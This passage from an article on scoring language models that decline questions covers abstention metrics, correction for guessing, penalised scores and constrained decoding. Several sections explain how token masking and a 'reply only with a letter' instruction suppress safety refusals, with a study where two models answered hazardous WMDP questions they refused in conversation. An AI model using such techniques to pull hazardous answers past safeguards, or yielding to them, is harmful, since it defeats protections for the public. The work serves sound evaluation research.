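| Whole-test accuracy if all declined questions were wrong | 38.2% | 28.9% |
| Whole-test accuracy if all declined questions were right | 39.2% | 63.9% |

(The paper prints 38.0% for GPT-4o's accuracy on attempted questions, but its other columns give 38.6%.)

GPT-4o has the higher overall score, and Claude has the higher accuracy on attempted questions. GPT-4o's range lies inside Claude's, so the results do not show which model could have answered more of the questions. Claude would have matched GPT-4o if it had answered 27% to 29% of its declined questions correctly. That is well below its 44.5% on the questions it attempted, but accuracy is usually lower on declined questions. Pan and colleagues found the highest Refusal Index in two other Claude models, so 44.5% probably overstates what Claude 3.5 Sonnet knew.

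The choice of questions also complicates the comparison. SimpleQA kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. This may have made the test harder for GPT-4o than for a model from another company.

### Abstention on Arctic science questions

Newer models differ even more in how often they decline. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers on the Arctic and gave eight models two versions of each. One version offered the right answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering". The other replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one, so that abstaining was the only correct choice. OpenAI's ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of the answerable versions, while OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2%.

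The paper reports a "reliable accuracy" of 0.540 for Astra, the highest of the eight models. The denominator includes answers to the versions with no right option, so this figure does not measure accuracy on answerable questions. A model that knew every answer and never abstained would score only 0.5. Accuracy on the answerable versions can be calculated from the paper's other figures. Astra's overall mark of 0.541 counts both right answers and abstentions when no option was right. Astra abstained on 74.1% of the unanswerable versions, which make up half of the test, so abstentions account for about 0.37 of the mark. The remaining 0.17 comes from right answers, which means Astra answered about 34% of the answerable versions correctly. The same calculation for three other models gives the table below, where the figures are approximate because the paper mixes medians with pooled rates.

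| Answerable versions only | Attempt rate | Correct, of all | Correct, of attempted | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 37% | 34% | 92% | 34% to 97% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 64% | 45% | 70% | 45% to 81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94% | 56% | 59% | 56% to 62% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 99.8% | 58% | 58% | 58% |

Accuracy on attempted questions falls from the top row to the bottom, while the share of all questions answered correctly rises. Astra would have matched 5.6 Sol if it had answered about 37% of its declined questions correctly. Random guessing among the four substantive options would get 25% of those questions right, leaving Astra at about 50% overall.

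Astra's 92% may also overstate its knowledge. When the right answer was missing from the options, it still picked a wrong one in 26% of cases, so some of its right answers probably came from choosing the most plausible option. But some of its abstentions may have been reasonable, since Wilcox and colleagues generated and checked the questions with language models, no expert reviewed them, and the rate of faulty answer keys is unknown.

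### When training changes both accuracy and abstention

Comparing a model before and after training raises the same problem, because the training may change which questions the model attempts. Suppose a model attempts 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 480 right. After training, it still gets those 480 right but also attempts 300 harder questions and gets 150 of them right. Its accuracy on attempted questions has fallen from 80% to 70%, even though it now answers 150 more questions correctly.

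Training a model to reason at length before answering can cause such a shift. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collected 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, such as a maths problem with key information removed. It compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary chat models they were trained from. The reasoning models abstained on 24% fewer of these questions on average, while s1.1 became more accurate on reasoning problems that had answers.

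Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 up to 4,096 tokens also improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often gave definite answers after reasoning that expressed doubt. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

These results show a loss of appropriate abstention, since the benchmark scores abstention on questions where it is the right response. They don't show how much the attempt rate changed on ordinary questions. Reasoning also doesn't always make a model reluctant to decline. All eight models in the Arctic study ran at high reasoning effort, and four of them abstained on more than a third of the answerable versions.

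### The correction for guessing

Exam theory has an old method for scoring people who answer different numbers of questions. Suppose that a test taker knows the answers to K questions, guesses at random on G others and leaves the rest blank. With k options per question, the expected numbers of right and wrong answers are

R = K + G/k and W = G(k − 1)/k

The second equation gives G/k = W/(k − 1), the number of lucky guesses. Subtracting it from the right answers leaves the number known:

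K = R − W/(k − 1)

On a four-option test, each wrong answer therefore costs a third of a point. If the test taker answers every one of N questions, then W = N − R. Writing p for R/N, the corrected share is

K/N = p − (1 − p)/(k − 1) = (p − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

This is chance-corrected accuracy, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect score.

Model B, which answered all 1,000 questions and got 320 right, has a corrected score of 320 − 680/3, or about 93 questions known. Model A, which also got 320 right but only 80 wrong, has a corrected score of about 293. The correction separates two models that have the same overall score.

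It does so by treating a blank as equivalent to a random guess. If model A had guessed on the 600 questions it declined, it would on average have got 150 more right and 450 more wrong, and the formula would again give 293. This is reasonable for someone who leaves a question blank because they have no idea. For a model that refused 600 hazardous questions on policy grounds, 293 is close to a minimum, because the formula counts all 600 as unknown. The formula also assumes that wrong answers come from blind guessing, so it gives too much credit to a model that rules out some options and guesses among the rest.

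### How psychometrics models omitted answers

Researchers who study exams also try to estimate what an omission reveals about the person. They usually separate questions that a student skips from those at the end that the student never reaches. Guo and Xu combine the standard model of test-taking, σ(a(θ − b)), in which θ is ability, with an equation for omissions. The probability of leaving a question unanswered is

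σ(γ₀ − τ + ζ + γ₁m + γ₂y)

where τ is a trait of the student that makes omissions less likely, ζ is the question's own tendency to attract omissions, and m is the number of earlier questions the student left unanswered. The last variable, y, is 1 if the student's answer would have been right and 0 if not, and its coefficient γ₂ is negative because people are less likely to skip what they know. The constant γ₀ sets the general level.

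The model also estimates the correlation between θ and τ across students. If the correlation is positive, more able students skip fewer questions, so a skipped question is evidence of low ability and should lower the estimate of θ. Guo and Xu treat omissions as ignorable when there is no correlation, though the γ₂ term still links skipping to correctness.

Within a single exam, skipping can be more strongly related to ability on some questions than on others. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) found that the probability of responding depended on ability for a group of mostly mathematics questions, but only weakly for those on logic and verbal comprehension. The paper concludes that penalising blanks on the first group is reasonable. Ignoring the blanks altogether would have changed which students the analysis grouped together.

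An evaluator could fit such a model to many language models that took the same test, but I would not trust it to fill in the answers that one language model refused to give. Guo and Xu simulated 500 test takers, and their method uses the pattern across all of them to interpret an omission. Students in the same exam skip questions for broadly similar reasons, but language models come from companies with different policies, so τ would mix caution about facts with rules about safety. A single trait also cannot describe a language model that answers every history question and refuses every virology question.

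### Scores that penalise errors

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues that benchmarks which give declined questions and wrong answers the same zero reward models for answering when they should abstain, and proposes scoring correct, wrong and abstained replies differently. Wei and colleagues describe a simple version: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −p for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability q of being right, an attempt is worth q − p(1 − q) on average, so attempting pays when

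q > p/(1 + p)

With p = 9, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. With p = 1/3 on a four-option test, the threshold is 25%, and the score is again the correction for guessing.

The choice of p can decide which model scores higher. On the SimpleQA figures, GPT-4o beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet for any penalty below about 0.38 and loses for any penalty above it. SimpleQA's own combined measure, the F-score, needs no penalty. It is the harmonic mean of the overall score and the accuracy on attempted questions, and GPT-4o leads on it by 38.4 to 35.0. But Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing. It equals 2C/(N + A), so an extra attempt raises it on average whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score, which for Claude would include a guess with an 18% chance of being right.

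A penalised score measures how useful a model's answers are to someone for whom a wrong answer does p times as much harm as a right answer does good. Ravikumar would apply it only to abstentions and assess policy refusals in separate safety tests, because including refusals would distort the measurement of capability. That separation is sensible, but it requires knowing why the model declined.

The score also does not show whether training removed an ability. In the earlier example, safety training left a model attempting half of the questions and still getting 64% of those right. On 100 questions with p = 1, its score would fall from 28 to 14. A model that still attempted every question but had lost the ability to answer some of them could also score 14, with 57 right and 43 wrong. The attempt rate would distinguish these two models, but it would not identify a model that had lost the ability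 to answer 50 questions and correctly declined them. That model and the safety-trained one would both have 32 right, 18 wrong and 50 declined. An evaluator has to obtain answers to the declined questions to tell them apart.

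## How constrained decoding makes refusal impossible

An evaluator can get answers to questions that a model declines by changing how its probabilities are turned into text. Constrained decoding gives probability zero to every token that would break a fixed output format. If the format allows only the letters A, B, C and D, the model has to produce one of them and cannot refuse.

### The algorithm

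The evaluator first defines the permitted outputs. For a four-option question, these can be four single letters. For a numerical answer, the evaluator can use a regular expression, which describes a text pattern such as an optional sign followed by digits.

Software then converts the definition into a finite-state machine. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) gives the standard definition of such a machine: a set of states, an alphabet, a start state, a set of accepting states where the output may end, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol. The machine for four letters needs two states, and A, B, C or D each move it from the start state to the accepting one.

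During generation, the software keeps track of the machine's current state. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) describes a loop that works as follows:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The software looks up which tokens lead out of the current state.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
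4. The decoder picks a token, the machine moves to its next state, and the loop starts again.

A model ends its reply by producing a special end token. The algorithm in *Suffix-Constrained Greedy Search Algorithms for Causal Language Models* (Hammal, Zweigenbaum and Corro, 2026) permits this token only when the output is complete, so the model cannot decline by returning an empty reply. Some formats are too complex for a finite-state machine, which cannot check brackets nested to arbitrary depth. For mathematical answers with nested brackets, the researchers used a grammar, which is a set of rules for building text, and a parser that works out the permitted tokens at each step.

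For a single letter, the rescaled probability of B is

P′(B) = p(B) / (p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D))

and the other letters work the same way. Suppose a model would probably begin its reply with the "I" of "I can't help with that":

| First token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| "I" (opening of a refusal) | 0.90 | 0 |
| A | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.1 |

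Before masking, the four letters have a total probability of 0.10, so dividing by that total makes each letter ten times as likely and keeps the ratios between them the same. In *Attention Meets Reachability*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) express the same operation as adding minus infinity to the raw score of each forbidden token before the scores are converted to probabilities.

A decoder that always picks the most likely token now answers B. One that samples from the token probabilities answers B only half the time, so if B is correct, sampling would understate the model's ability.

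### The probability that the mask discards

The discarded 0.90 measures refusal, and the evaluator should record it. If the refusal had a probability of 0.9999 and the letters shared the remaining 0.0001 in the same proportions, their rescaled values would be identical. The discarded probability, which the model has already computed, therefore shows how close the model was to answering without the constraint, while the forced letter doesn't. It can also reveal changes that a count of refusals misses. For example, if training lowers it from 0.90 to 0.60, a decoder that always takes the most likely token will still produce a refusal.

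Some of the discarded probability may belong to ordinary answers, such as one that begins "The answer is B". An evaluator should therefore save the most likely discarded tokens along with the total. Kainan and Zychlinski successfully recognised refusals from first-token probabilities, which suggests that the openings of refusals and ordinary answers are usually easy to tell apart.

A mask can also let part of a refusal through. On a test with ten options, lettered A to J, the "I" of "I can't help with that" is a permitted token and would count as choosing option I. Hammal and colleagues allowed letters up to J, but their format put the words "The answer is:" first, and a refusal is much less likely to begin after those words.

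### Four procedures for getting a letter

Only some of the procedures that evaluators use to get a letter from a model prevent it from declining.

| Procedure | What the evaluator does | Can the model still decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | Tells the model to reply with a letter and lets it write freely | Yes |
| Reading the most likely token | Looks at the model's first choice from its whole vocabulary | Yes, the first choice may open a refusal |
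| Comparing the answer letters | Looks only at the probabilities of A, B, C and D and takes the highest | No |
| Masking during longer generation | Applies the mask at every token of the reply | Only if the format has room for a refusal |

For a one-token reply, comparing the probabilities of the answer letters gives the same answer as masking every other token and taking the most likely one left. In longer replies, the format may leave room to decline. For example, if a JSON "answer" field accepts only four letters, the model must choose one, but if the field accepts any text, the model can write "I can't help with that" and still produce valid JSON.

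In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found non-answers of this kind from OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano, which sometimes filled the answer field of a maths problem with placeholder text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) let models return an empty value for reading questions that had no answer.

Comparing the letters rules out refusal, but it can badly understate ability if the evaluator reads them at the wrong place in the reply. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) scored one model, recorded as Qwen3-14B, in several ways on the same 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model scored 77.2% when it wrote a reply and a program extracted the letter. Comparing the letters after a plain prompt with five worked examples gave 75.8%. Comparing them at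 the first position of a chat reply gave 21.1%, because the model did not reliably put its answer there.

That score is close to chance, so it could easily be mistaken for lost knowledge. The same mismatch lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6, so a check on one model does not carry over to another. If the discarded probability is large and consists of ordinary openings, the letters may be in the wrong place.

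### Why masking distorts longer answers

The mask checks whether a token can still lead to a permitted output, but not how likely the model is to produce the rest of that output. This can turn a refusal into a wrong answer. Suppose a chemistry question has two permitted answers, "Iodine" and "Bromine", which the model's vocabulary splits into "I" + "odine" and "Brom" + "ine". The model gives "I" a probability of 0.6, mostly as the start of "I can't help with that". If "I" is chosen, the mask then allows only "odine", so the output is "Iodine" even if the correct answer is "Bromine".

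| Answer | First token | Permitted continuation | Product | Share of permitted probability | Share under masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 2% | 60% |
| Bromine | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 98% | 40% |

Both first tokens, "I" and the start of "Bromine", can begin a permitted answer, so the mask removes neither. If the decoder picks "I", the mask removes the rest of the refusal, and the probability of "odine" rises from 0.01 to 1. Masking therefore gives "Iodine" 60% of the time, although the unmasked model gives "Bromine" about 98% of the probability it assigns to permitted answers. A decoder that always takes the most likely token would answer "Iodine" every time. The mask discards no probability at the first step, so an evaluator who checked only that step would see nothing wrong. Evaluators therefore need to record the discarded share at every step.

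To match the model's own preferences among permitted outputs, each token v would need the probability

p(v)h(v) / Σ p(w)h(w)

where the sum runs over all permitted next tokens w, and h(v) is the probability that the model, left alone after v, would finish a permitted output. Masking leaves out h. Alpay and Senturk prove limits on the resulting error that depend on how much h varies among the permitted tokens. If it is the same for all of them, there is no distortion, which is why a reply of one letter is safe when the evaluator ignores whatever would have followed.

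Masking can distort a model's answers even when the model has no preference among them. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes strings of five binary digits, all equally likely. The format permits 00000 and the sixteen strings that begin with 1. Each permitted string should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because half of all strings begin with 0 and 00000 is the only one of those permitted.

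### Corrections for the distortion

The simplest correction is to let the model write freely and discard every output that breaks the format. The remaining outputs occur in exactly the proportions set by the model's own probabilities, but a model that gives an answer in the required format once in a thousand runs needs a thousand runs per answer on average. The method is therefore least useful for models that nearly always refuse.

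Several faster methods approximate the same result. Lee and colleagues list three families:

- Adaptive sampling uses earlier attempts to adjust the probabilities for later ones.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from one permitted output and repeatedly proposes changes to it.
- Sequential Monte Carlo develops several partial outputs in parallel and drops the less promising ones.

Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model, SHIM, to estimate h. They collect 1,000 free outputs for each grammar, record which ones fit it, and train SHIM to predict success from the parser's state and the next token. The decoder then multiplies each permitted token's probability by SHIM's estimate. On average across the tested grammars, the full version came four to five times closer to the target distribution than masking did, by a standard measure of difference. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking,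 while an adaptive sampling method took up to 20 times as long. But if a model refuses nearly every request, almost none of the 1,000 outputs will fit the grammar, and SHIM will have little to learn from.

*GrammarRL* (2026) changes the language model itself, using reinforcement learning to reward good complete outputs generated under the mask. This may suit a product, but an evaluator would then be measuring a different model from the one that refused.

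When a test permits only a few answers, the evaluator can skip these methods, multiply the token probabilities along each complete answer, and compare the products, as in the iodine table. Single-letter answers are simpler still because they are all the same length, and longer answers tend to get lower products.

### How much accuracy the format costs

Format cost is the change in a model's accuracy caused by forcing it to answer in a set format. Hammal and colleagues measured it for the open model OLMo 2 13B on three sets of maths problems and two multiple-choice tests. They had the model reply freely, give only a constrained answer, or reply freely and then add a constrained answer.

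| Test | Free reply | Constrained answer only | Free reply, then constrained answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 84.9% | 16.1% | 87.7% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 38.0% | 11.6% | 38.2% |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 83.6% | 52.6% | 84.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 83.7% | 79.5% | 83.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.2% | 78.0% | 77.9% |

Accuracy in maths fell sharply when the model had no chance to write out intermediate steps. The mask did not cause this loss, because accuracy recovered when the model replied freely before giving a constrained answer. Forcing the model to answer immediately with a letter therefore tests recall much better than it tests calculation.

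Even on recall questions, a small change of format can greatly lower a model's score. Schall and de Melo tested eleven open models on MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, with and without a fragment of JSON in front of the answer. For nine of the models, the scores differed by at most about 4 points. With the JSON, Phi-3 fell from 67.4% to 55.4%, and the chat version of Llama 3 8B fell from 54.4% to 41.0%, though the paper's discussion names only Phi-3 as an exception. These two drops can't be explained by refusal, which this scoring method makes impossible, or by lost knowledge.

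When models have to write longer structured replies, either the format instructions or the mask may lower accuracy. Lee and colleagues separated the two effects by giving models the same instructions with and without the mask. They tested six open models on competition maths, graduate science and logic puzzles in four formats. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Adding the mask lowered it by a further 1.6 points, from 57.3% to 55.7%, even though it raised the share of replies in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%.

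Verma found the opposite pattern on 200 GSM8K problems with JSON, in tests with five random seeds.

| Model | Free reply | JSON requested | JSON enforced by mask | Cost of the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 points |

Requesting JSON helped two of the three models, while the mask hurt all three, Llama most. The two studies disagree only partly because they tested different models. Both tested Qwen3-8B with JSON, and the mask lowered its score by about 6.5 points on Lee and colleagues' maths problems but by only 1.2 in Verma's study. Lee and colleagues used harder problems, and the formats may also have differed. The average loss from formatting in either study is therefore a poor guide to the loss on another model or test.

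Constrained decoding can especially reduce the accuracy of small models. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on 1,000 synthetic problems each. Replacing a request for JSON with a mask raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but answer accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All its entries were valid with or without the mask, but the mask reduced the share with the right content from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors under the mask were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. A reader who saw only the entries produced under the mask would probably conclude that the model could not do the task.

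Constraints sometimes raise accuracy, usually because they stop a model from producing unusable text. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), a weak model rose from 0% to 75% when the decoder enforced JSON, while the much larger Hermes-4-405B fell from 92.5% to 35.0% on its first try. Schall and de Melo report that models without chat training often benefit. On their reading test, Llama 3 8B without that training improved from 42.5% to 59.6%, but three of the five such models did worse. Because constraints can raise or lower accuracy, evaluators need to compare a model's forced-answer accuracy with its accuracy on questions it answers freely.

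### Reasoning before the constrained answer

Letting a model reason freely before it gives a formatted answer usually recovers the lost accuracy, because the model can use its written steps when it chooses the answer. Lee and colleagues tried this in two ways, each on 72 combinations of model, test and format. When the model answered freely and then rewrote its answer in the required format, accuracy rose significantly in 42 combinations and fell in 2. When the model reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before writing a formatted reply, accuracy rose in 43 and fell in 11.

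The evaluator has to decide when the free part ends. Hammal and colleagues show that a format allowing any text followed by an answer does not constrain the next token, because every token could belong to the free text. Their simplest solution lets the model finish its reply, removes the end token, and then generates "The answer is:" and a letter or number under the mask. Another approach, which Lee and colleagues attribute to *Thinking Before Constraining*, turns the mask on when a trigger appears in the model's output.

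A model that can reason freely before giving its answer can also refuse during that reasoning. It can write "I can't help with this request", after which the mask forces it to add "The answer is: B". That letter may not be the one the model would have chosen after working on the question. If the mask applies only after a trigger, a model that refuses may never produce the trigger.

Earlier text can make a model's answers less accurate even when no one has trained the model to refuse. Hammal and colleagues found that OLMo 2 13B, before chat training, scored 72.7% on ARC-Challenge when it had to answer immediately but 42.3% when the constrained answer followed a free reply.

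An evaluator who allows reasoning should check the free text for refusals and separately report any forced answers that follow them. The evaluator should also check that the token limit leaves room for an answer. Verma found that Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on and a limit of 256 tokens, used every token on reasoning for every GSM8K problem and scored 8.4%. For recall questions, requiring the answer letter immediately avoids both problems and, for many models, reduces accuracy only slightly.

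### What access the method needs

The evaluator, or whoever runs the model, must be able to change the probabilities before the decoder picks a token. Anyone with the model's weights can do this with free software. One such tool, *SGLang* (2023), saves time by skipping ahead when the format allows only one continuation. Verma found that enforcing JSON with a current engine, vLLM, made generation 1.05 to 1.27 times slower, so speed is rarely a reason to avoid constrained decoding.

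Researchers once could not use constrained decoding on commercial models. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) ruled out OpenAI's interface because it did not reveal the probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Providers have since begun to apply masks on their servers. Lee and colleagues used this feature with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI's interface accepted grammars for all four formats in their study, while the other two enforced only JSON.

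JSON is enough to constrain answers on a multiple-choice test, since the evaluator can list the permitted letters as the only values of one field. Providers limit the length of such lists, but the limits are far above four letters. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) reports documented limits of about 120 values for Google's Gemini, about 200 for Anthropic and 1,000 for OpenAI.

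When a commercial interface forces a model to answer with a letter, the evaluator may not learn how much probability the mask discarded, so the answer is less informative than one from an open model. A separate run without the mask can help if the provider reveals the most likely tokens. For GPT-4o, the evaluator can get the top twenty and add up the probabilities of those that would begin a refusal. Any answer letter missing from the list can be no more likely than the twentieth token.

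A provider's constrained decoding does not guarantee an answer. A safety filter like the one on Claude Fable 5 can block a question before the model starts to write, and an interface might let a refusal bypass the required format. An evaluator can check for either problem by first sending a few requests that the model is known to refuse.

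## What models answer when they are not free to decline

Evaluators can sometimes get answers from a model that declines without using a mask. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models, almost stopped refusing hazardous questions when Epifantsev and colleagues gave them four options and asked them to answer with a letter. Llama also chose the right option about as often on questions it had usually refused as on those it had never refused.

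### WMDP with and without options

The researchers put all 3,668 WMDP questions to both models in two versions. In the multiple-choice version, they told the model it was an exam assistant and should output only the letter of the correct answer. In the open-ended version, they left out the options and told the model to answer as accurately as possible. They reworded 830 questions that made no sense without the options, such as those that begin "Which of the following genes".

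The researchers asked Llama each open-ended question 10 times and Qwen each one 8 times. They searched the replies for phrases such as "I can't" to find refusals. They sorted Llama's questions into those it never refused, those it refused in 1 to 5 runs, and those it refused in 6 to 10. Qwen refused so rarely that they used only two groups for its questions, refused and never refused. The published reply counts imply refusal rates of about 10% for Llama and 1.3% for Qwen.

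For the multiple-choice version, the researchers took the most likely next token from the model's whole vocabulary and counted anything other than A, B, C or D as a refusal. The models could therefore still refuse, which would have been impossible if all other tokens had been masked. But refusals fell almost to zero, even on questions that Llama had refused in most of its open-ended runs.

Accuracy stayed roughly flat across the groups. The number of times a model refused a question had no statistically significant correlation with whether it picked the right option. In several subject areas, Llama did as well or better on the questions it usually refused.

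This pattern suggests policy refusal. If Llama had declined because it did not know the answers, it should have done worse on the questions it usually declined. The result doesn't prove that accuracy was equal, though, because a significance test can miss a modest difference. The evidence from Qwen is weaker. The paper reports 40 right and 27 wrong answers among the questions Qwen refused, or 60% correct, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. That is well above the 25% expected from guessing, but accuracy on these questions could still differ moderately from accuracy on the rest.

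### Why the refusals disappeared

The multiple-choice version differed from the open-ended one in both its options and its instructions, so Epifantsev and colleagues tested these separately. They used 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly in multiple choice. When they gave the options but no instruction about format, the reply had about a 0.5 probability of opening with "I", as in "I can't help with that". Adding an instruction to output only a letter cut that probability to about 0.05.

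A sentence that only described the question as multiple choice had much less effect and left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52. The result held for three wordings of the letter instruction and did not depend on where the instruction appeared in the prompt. Most of the effect therefore came from the instruction, not the options. The instruction also raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75, but that figure is inflated because the researchers had selected questions that Llama got right.

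These results depend on how well the first token indicates a refusal. The researchers checked this on all their open-ended replies, using "I" as the marker for Llama and "I" or "As" for Qwen, which sometimes begins a refusal with "As a language model".

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that open with the marker | 99.5% | 94.4% |
| Other replies that open with the marker | 1.7% | 0.8% |
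| Share of marked replies that are refusals (calculated) | 87% | 60% |

The last row is lower for Qwen because Qwen rarely refuses. The check is also partly circular, because the researchers identified refusals by phrases such as "I cannot", which begin with the marker. A refusal worded differently would count as an ordinary reply. They also checked only open-ended replies. A multiple-choice reply could begin "I think the answer is B", so some of the 0.5 may not have been refusal.

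To explain the effect, the researchers used the tuned lens, a technique that estimates the model's next token from the activity at each of its successive layers. In multiple choice, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen, while the probability of the refusal marker stayed near zero. In the open-ended version, the marker's probability rose gradually, from layer 11 to 25 in Llama and from layer 16 to 35 in Qwen. The researchers conclude that the model settles on a letter before the refusal signal can build up. The marker starts rising at an earlier layer in the open-ended version than the letter does in multiple choice, so their explanation depends on the letter finishing its rise first.

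Two further measurements support this account in Llama. On questions it usually refused, its internal activity resembled the activity typical of refusals about three times as strongly in the open-ended version as in the multiple-choice one. When the researchers disabled the ten components that contributed most to the answer letters, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal marker rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random components from the same layers had little effect. But without the letter instruction, the probability of the refusal marker was 0.5, so these ten components explain only a small part of the change.

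In Qwen, the difference in internal activity was small and noisy, and refusals did not return when the researchers disabled the corresponding components. The causal evidence therefore comes from a single small model. The change in behaviour is better established because it appeared in both models, so a multiple-choice WMDP score is very little help in predicting whether a model would refuse the same questions in conversation. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting an open-ended test alongside the score.

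### Survey figures that models said they could not recall

Llama's refusals on WMDP hid a good deal of knowledge, but other abstentions may hide very little. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) studied models that simulate survey respondents. Their answers may match a published survey simply because they have memorized its results, so Doudkin asked Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra for those results directly.

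Doudkin asked each model about six survey questions, ten times per question. Each prompt named the survey, its date and the question, and allowed the answer "unknown". The models declined in all 180 calls, with the explanation that they could not reliably recall the figures.

Doudkin then removed the "unknown" option and told the models to give their best recollection. Two of them complied. For comparison, Doudkin had earlier used a neutral prompt to ask them what percentage of the population would choose each answer. The errors below are average distances from the published percentages, in percentage points.

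| | Neutral prompt | Forced recollection | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complying model | 7.65 | 7.11 | 0.54 |
| The other | 8.84 | 7.27 | 1.57 |

The improvement is better evidence of memory than the size of the error is, because the models could estimate many of these figures without having seen the survey. On a question about life events such as marriage and illness, someone who gave the same percentage for every answer would be off by at least 9.37 points on average. Under the neutral prompt, the three models were off by 2.13 to 2.90 points.

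Doudkin thinks the improvement may reflect some weak recall. Models that remembered the tables should have come much closer to the real figures, and naming the survey did not correct their typical mistakes. For example, 3.9% of real respondents had been victims of a crime, but the estimate was 8.4% with the neutral prompt and 10.1% with the prompt that named the survey.

The forced prompt removed the chance to decline, but it also gave the survey's name and date, which could improve an estimate without any memory of the results. The smaller of the two improvements could also be ordinary variation between runs, because when Doudkin repeated one simulated survey with identical settings, its error changed by about a point, which is more than that improvement. (Doudkin discloses a commercial interest in simulated surveys, though the paper mostly criticises the usual way of validating them.) The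 models' claim that they could not reliably recall the figures was therefore roughly accurate, even though they could make informed estimates.

### Guessing from the options

A correct letter shows knowledge only if the model could not have worked it out from the options. Many WMDP questions do not meet this condition. In the biology part, the longest option is correct in 42% of questions, according to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), and options such as "All of the above" are usually right. The researchers tested a small Google model, gemma-2b-it, with the options in all 24 possible orders. It answered 172 questions correctly in every order, and it still did so for 39 of them when the researchers removed the question and left only the options.

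*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested three models on 1,273 biology questions, showing them only the answer options. All three chose correctly on 405 questions, or 32%. Three models guessing independently at random would all be right on about 20. The researchers removed those 405 questions to make a harder version with 868.

Other benchmarks have the same weakness. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a model that saw only the answer options scored 51% on MMMU Pro, a test about images with ten options per question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models beat chance from the options alone with or without reasoning, and that much longer reasoning did not significantly raise their options-only scores.

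Shortcuts of this kind weaken the inference from Llama's flat accuracy on WMDP. Suppose a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate s. Its accuracy is then

K + (1 − K)s

If a model knows the answers to 40% of the questions it never refuses and 20% of those it usually refuses, guessing blindly among four options on the rest gives accuracies of 55% and 40%. If clues in the options raise the success rate of its guesses to 50%, the accuracies become 70% and 60%. The gap in knowledge is 20 points in both cases, but the gap in accuracy shrinks from 15 points to 10, which could easily go undetected in a small sample.

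An evaluator can check whether a model could have guessed the answers by showing it only the options from the refused questions. Subtracting its accuracy on this test from the forced-answer accuracy would overcorrect. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* points out that a model that could guess from the options does not necessarily do so when it also sees the question. If a model gets 60% right with the question and 45% without it, it may also know the answers to many of the questions in that 45%.

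### Recognising an answer and producing it

Even when the options contain no clues, picking the right answer can be easier than producing it. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, tested this by asking models to choose between the true answer and a free-form answer of their own that had scored below 0.5. Reasoning models chose the true answer 71% to 84% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The paper acknowledges that historical simulation may be unusual in being much easier to judge than to do.

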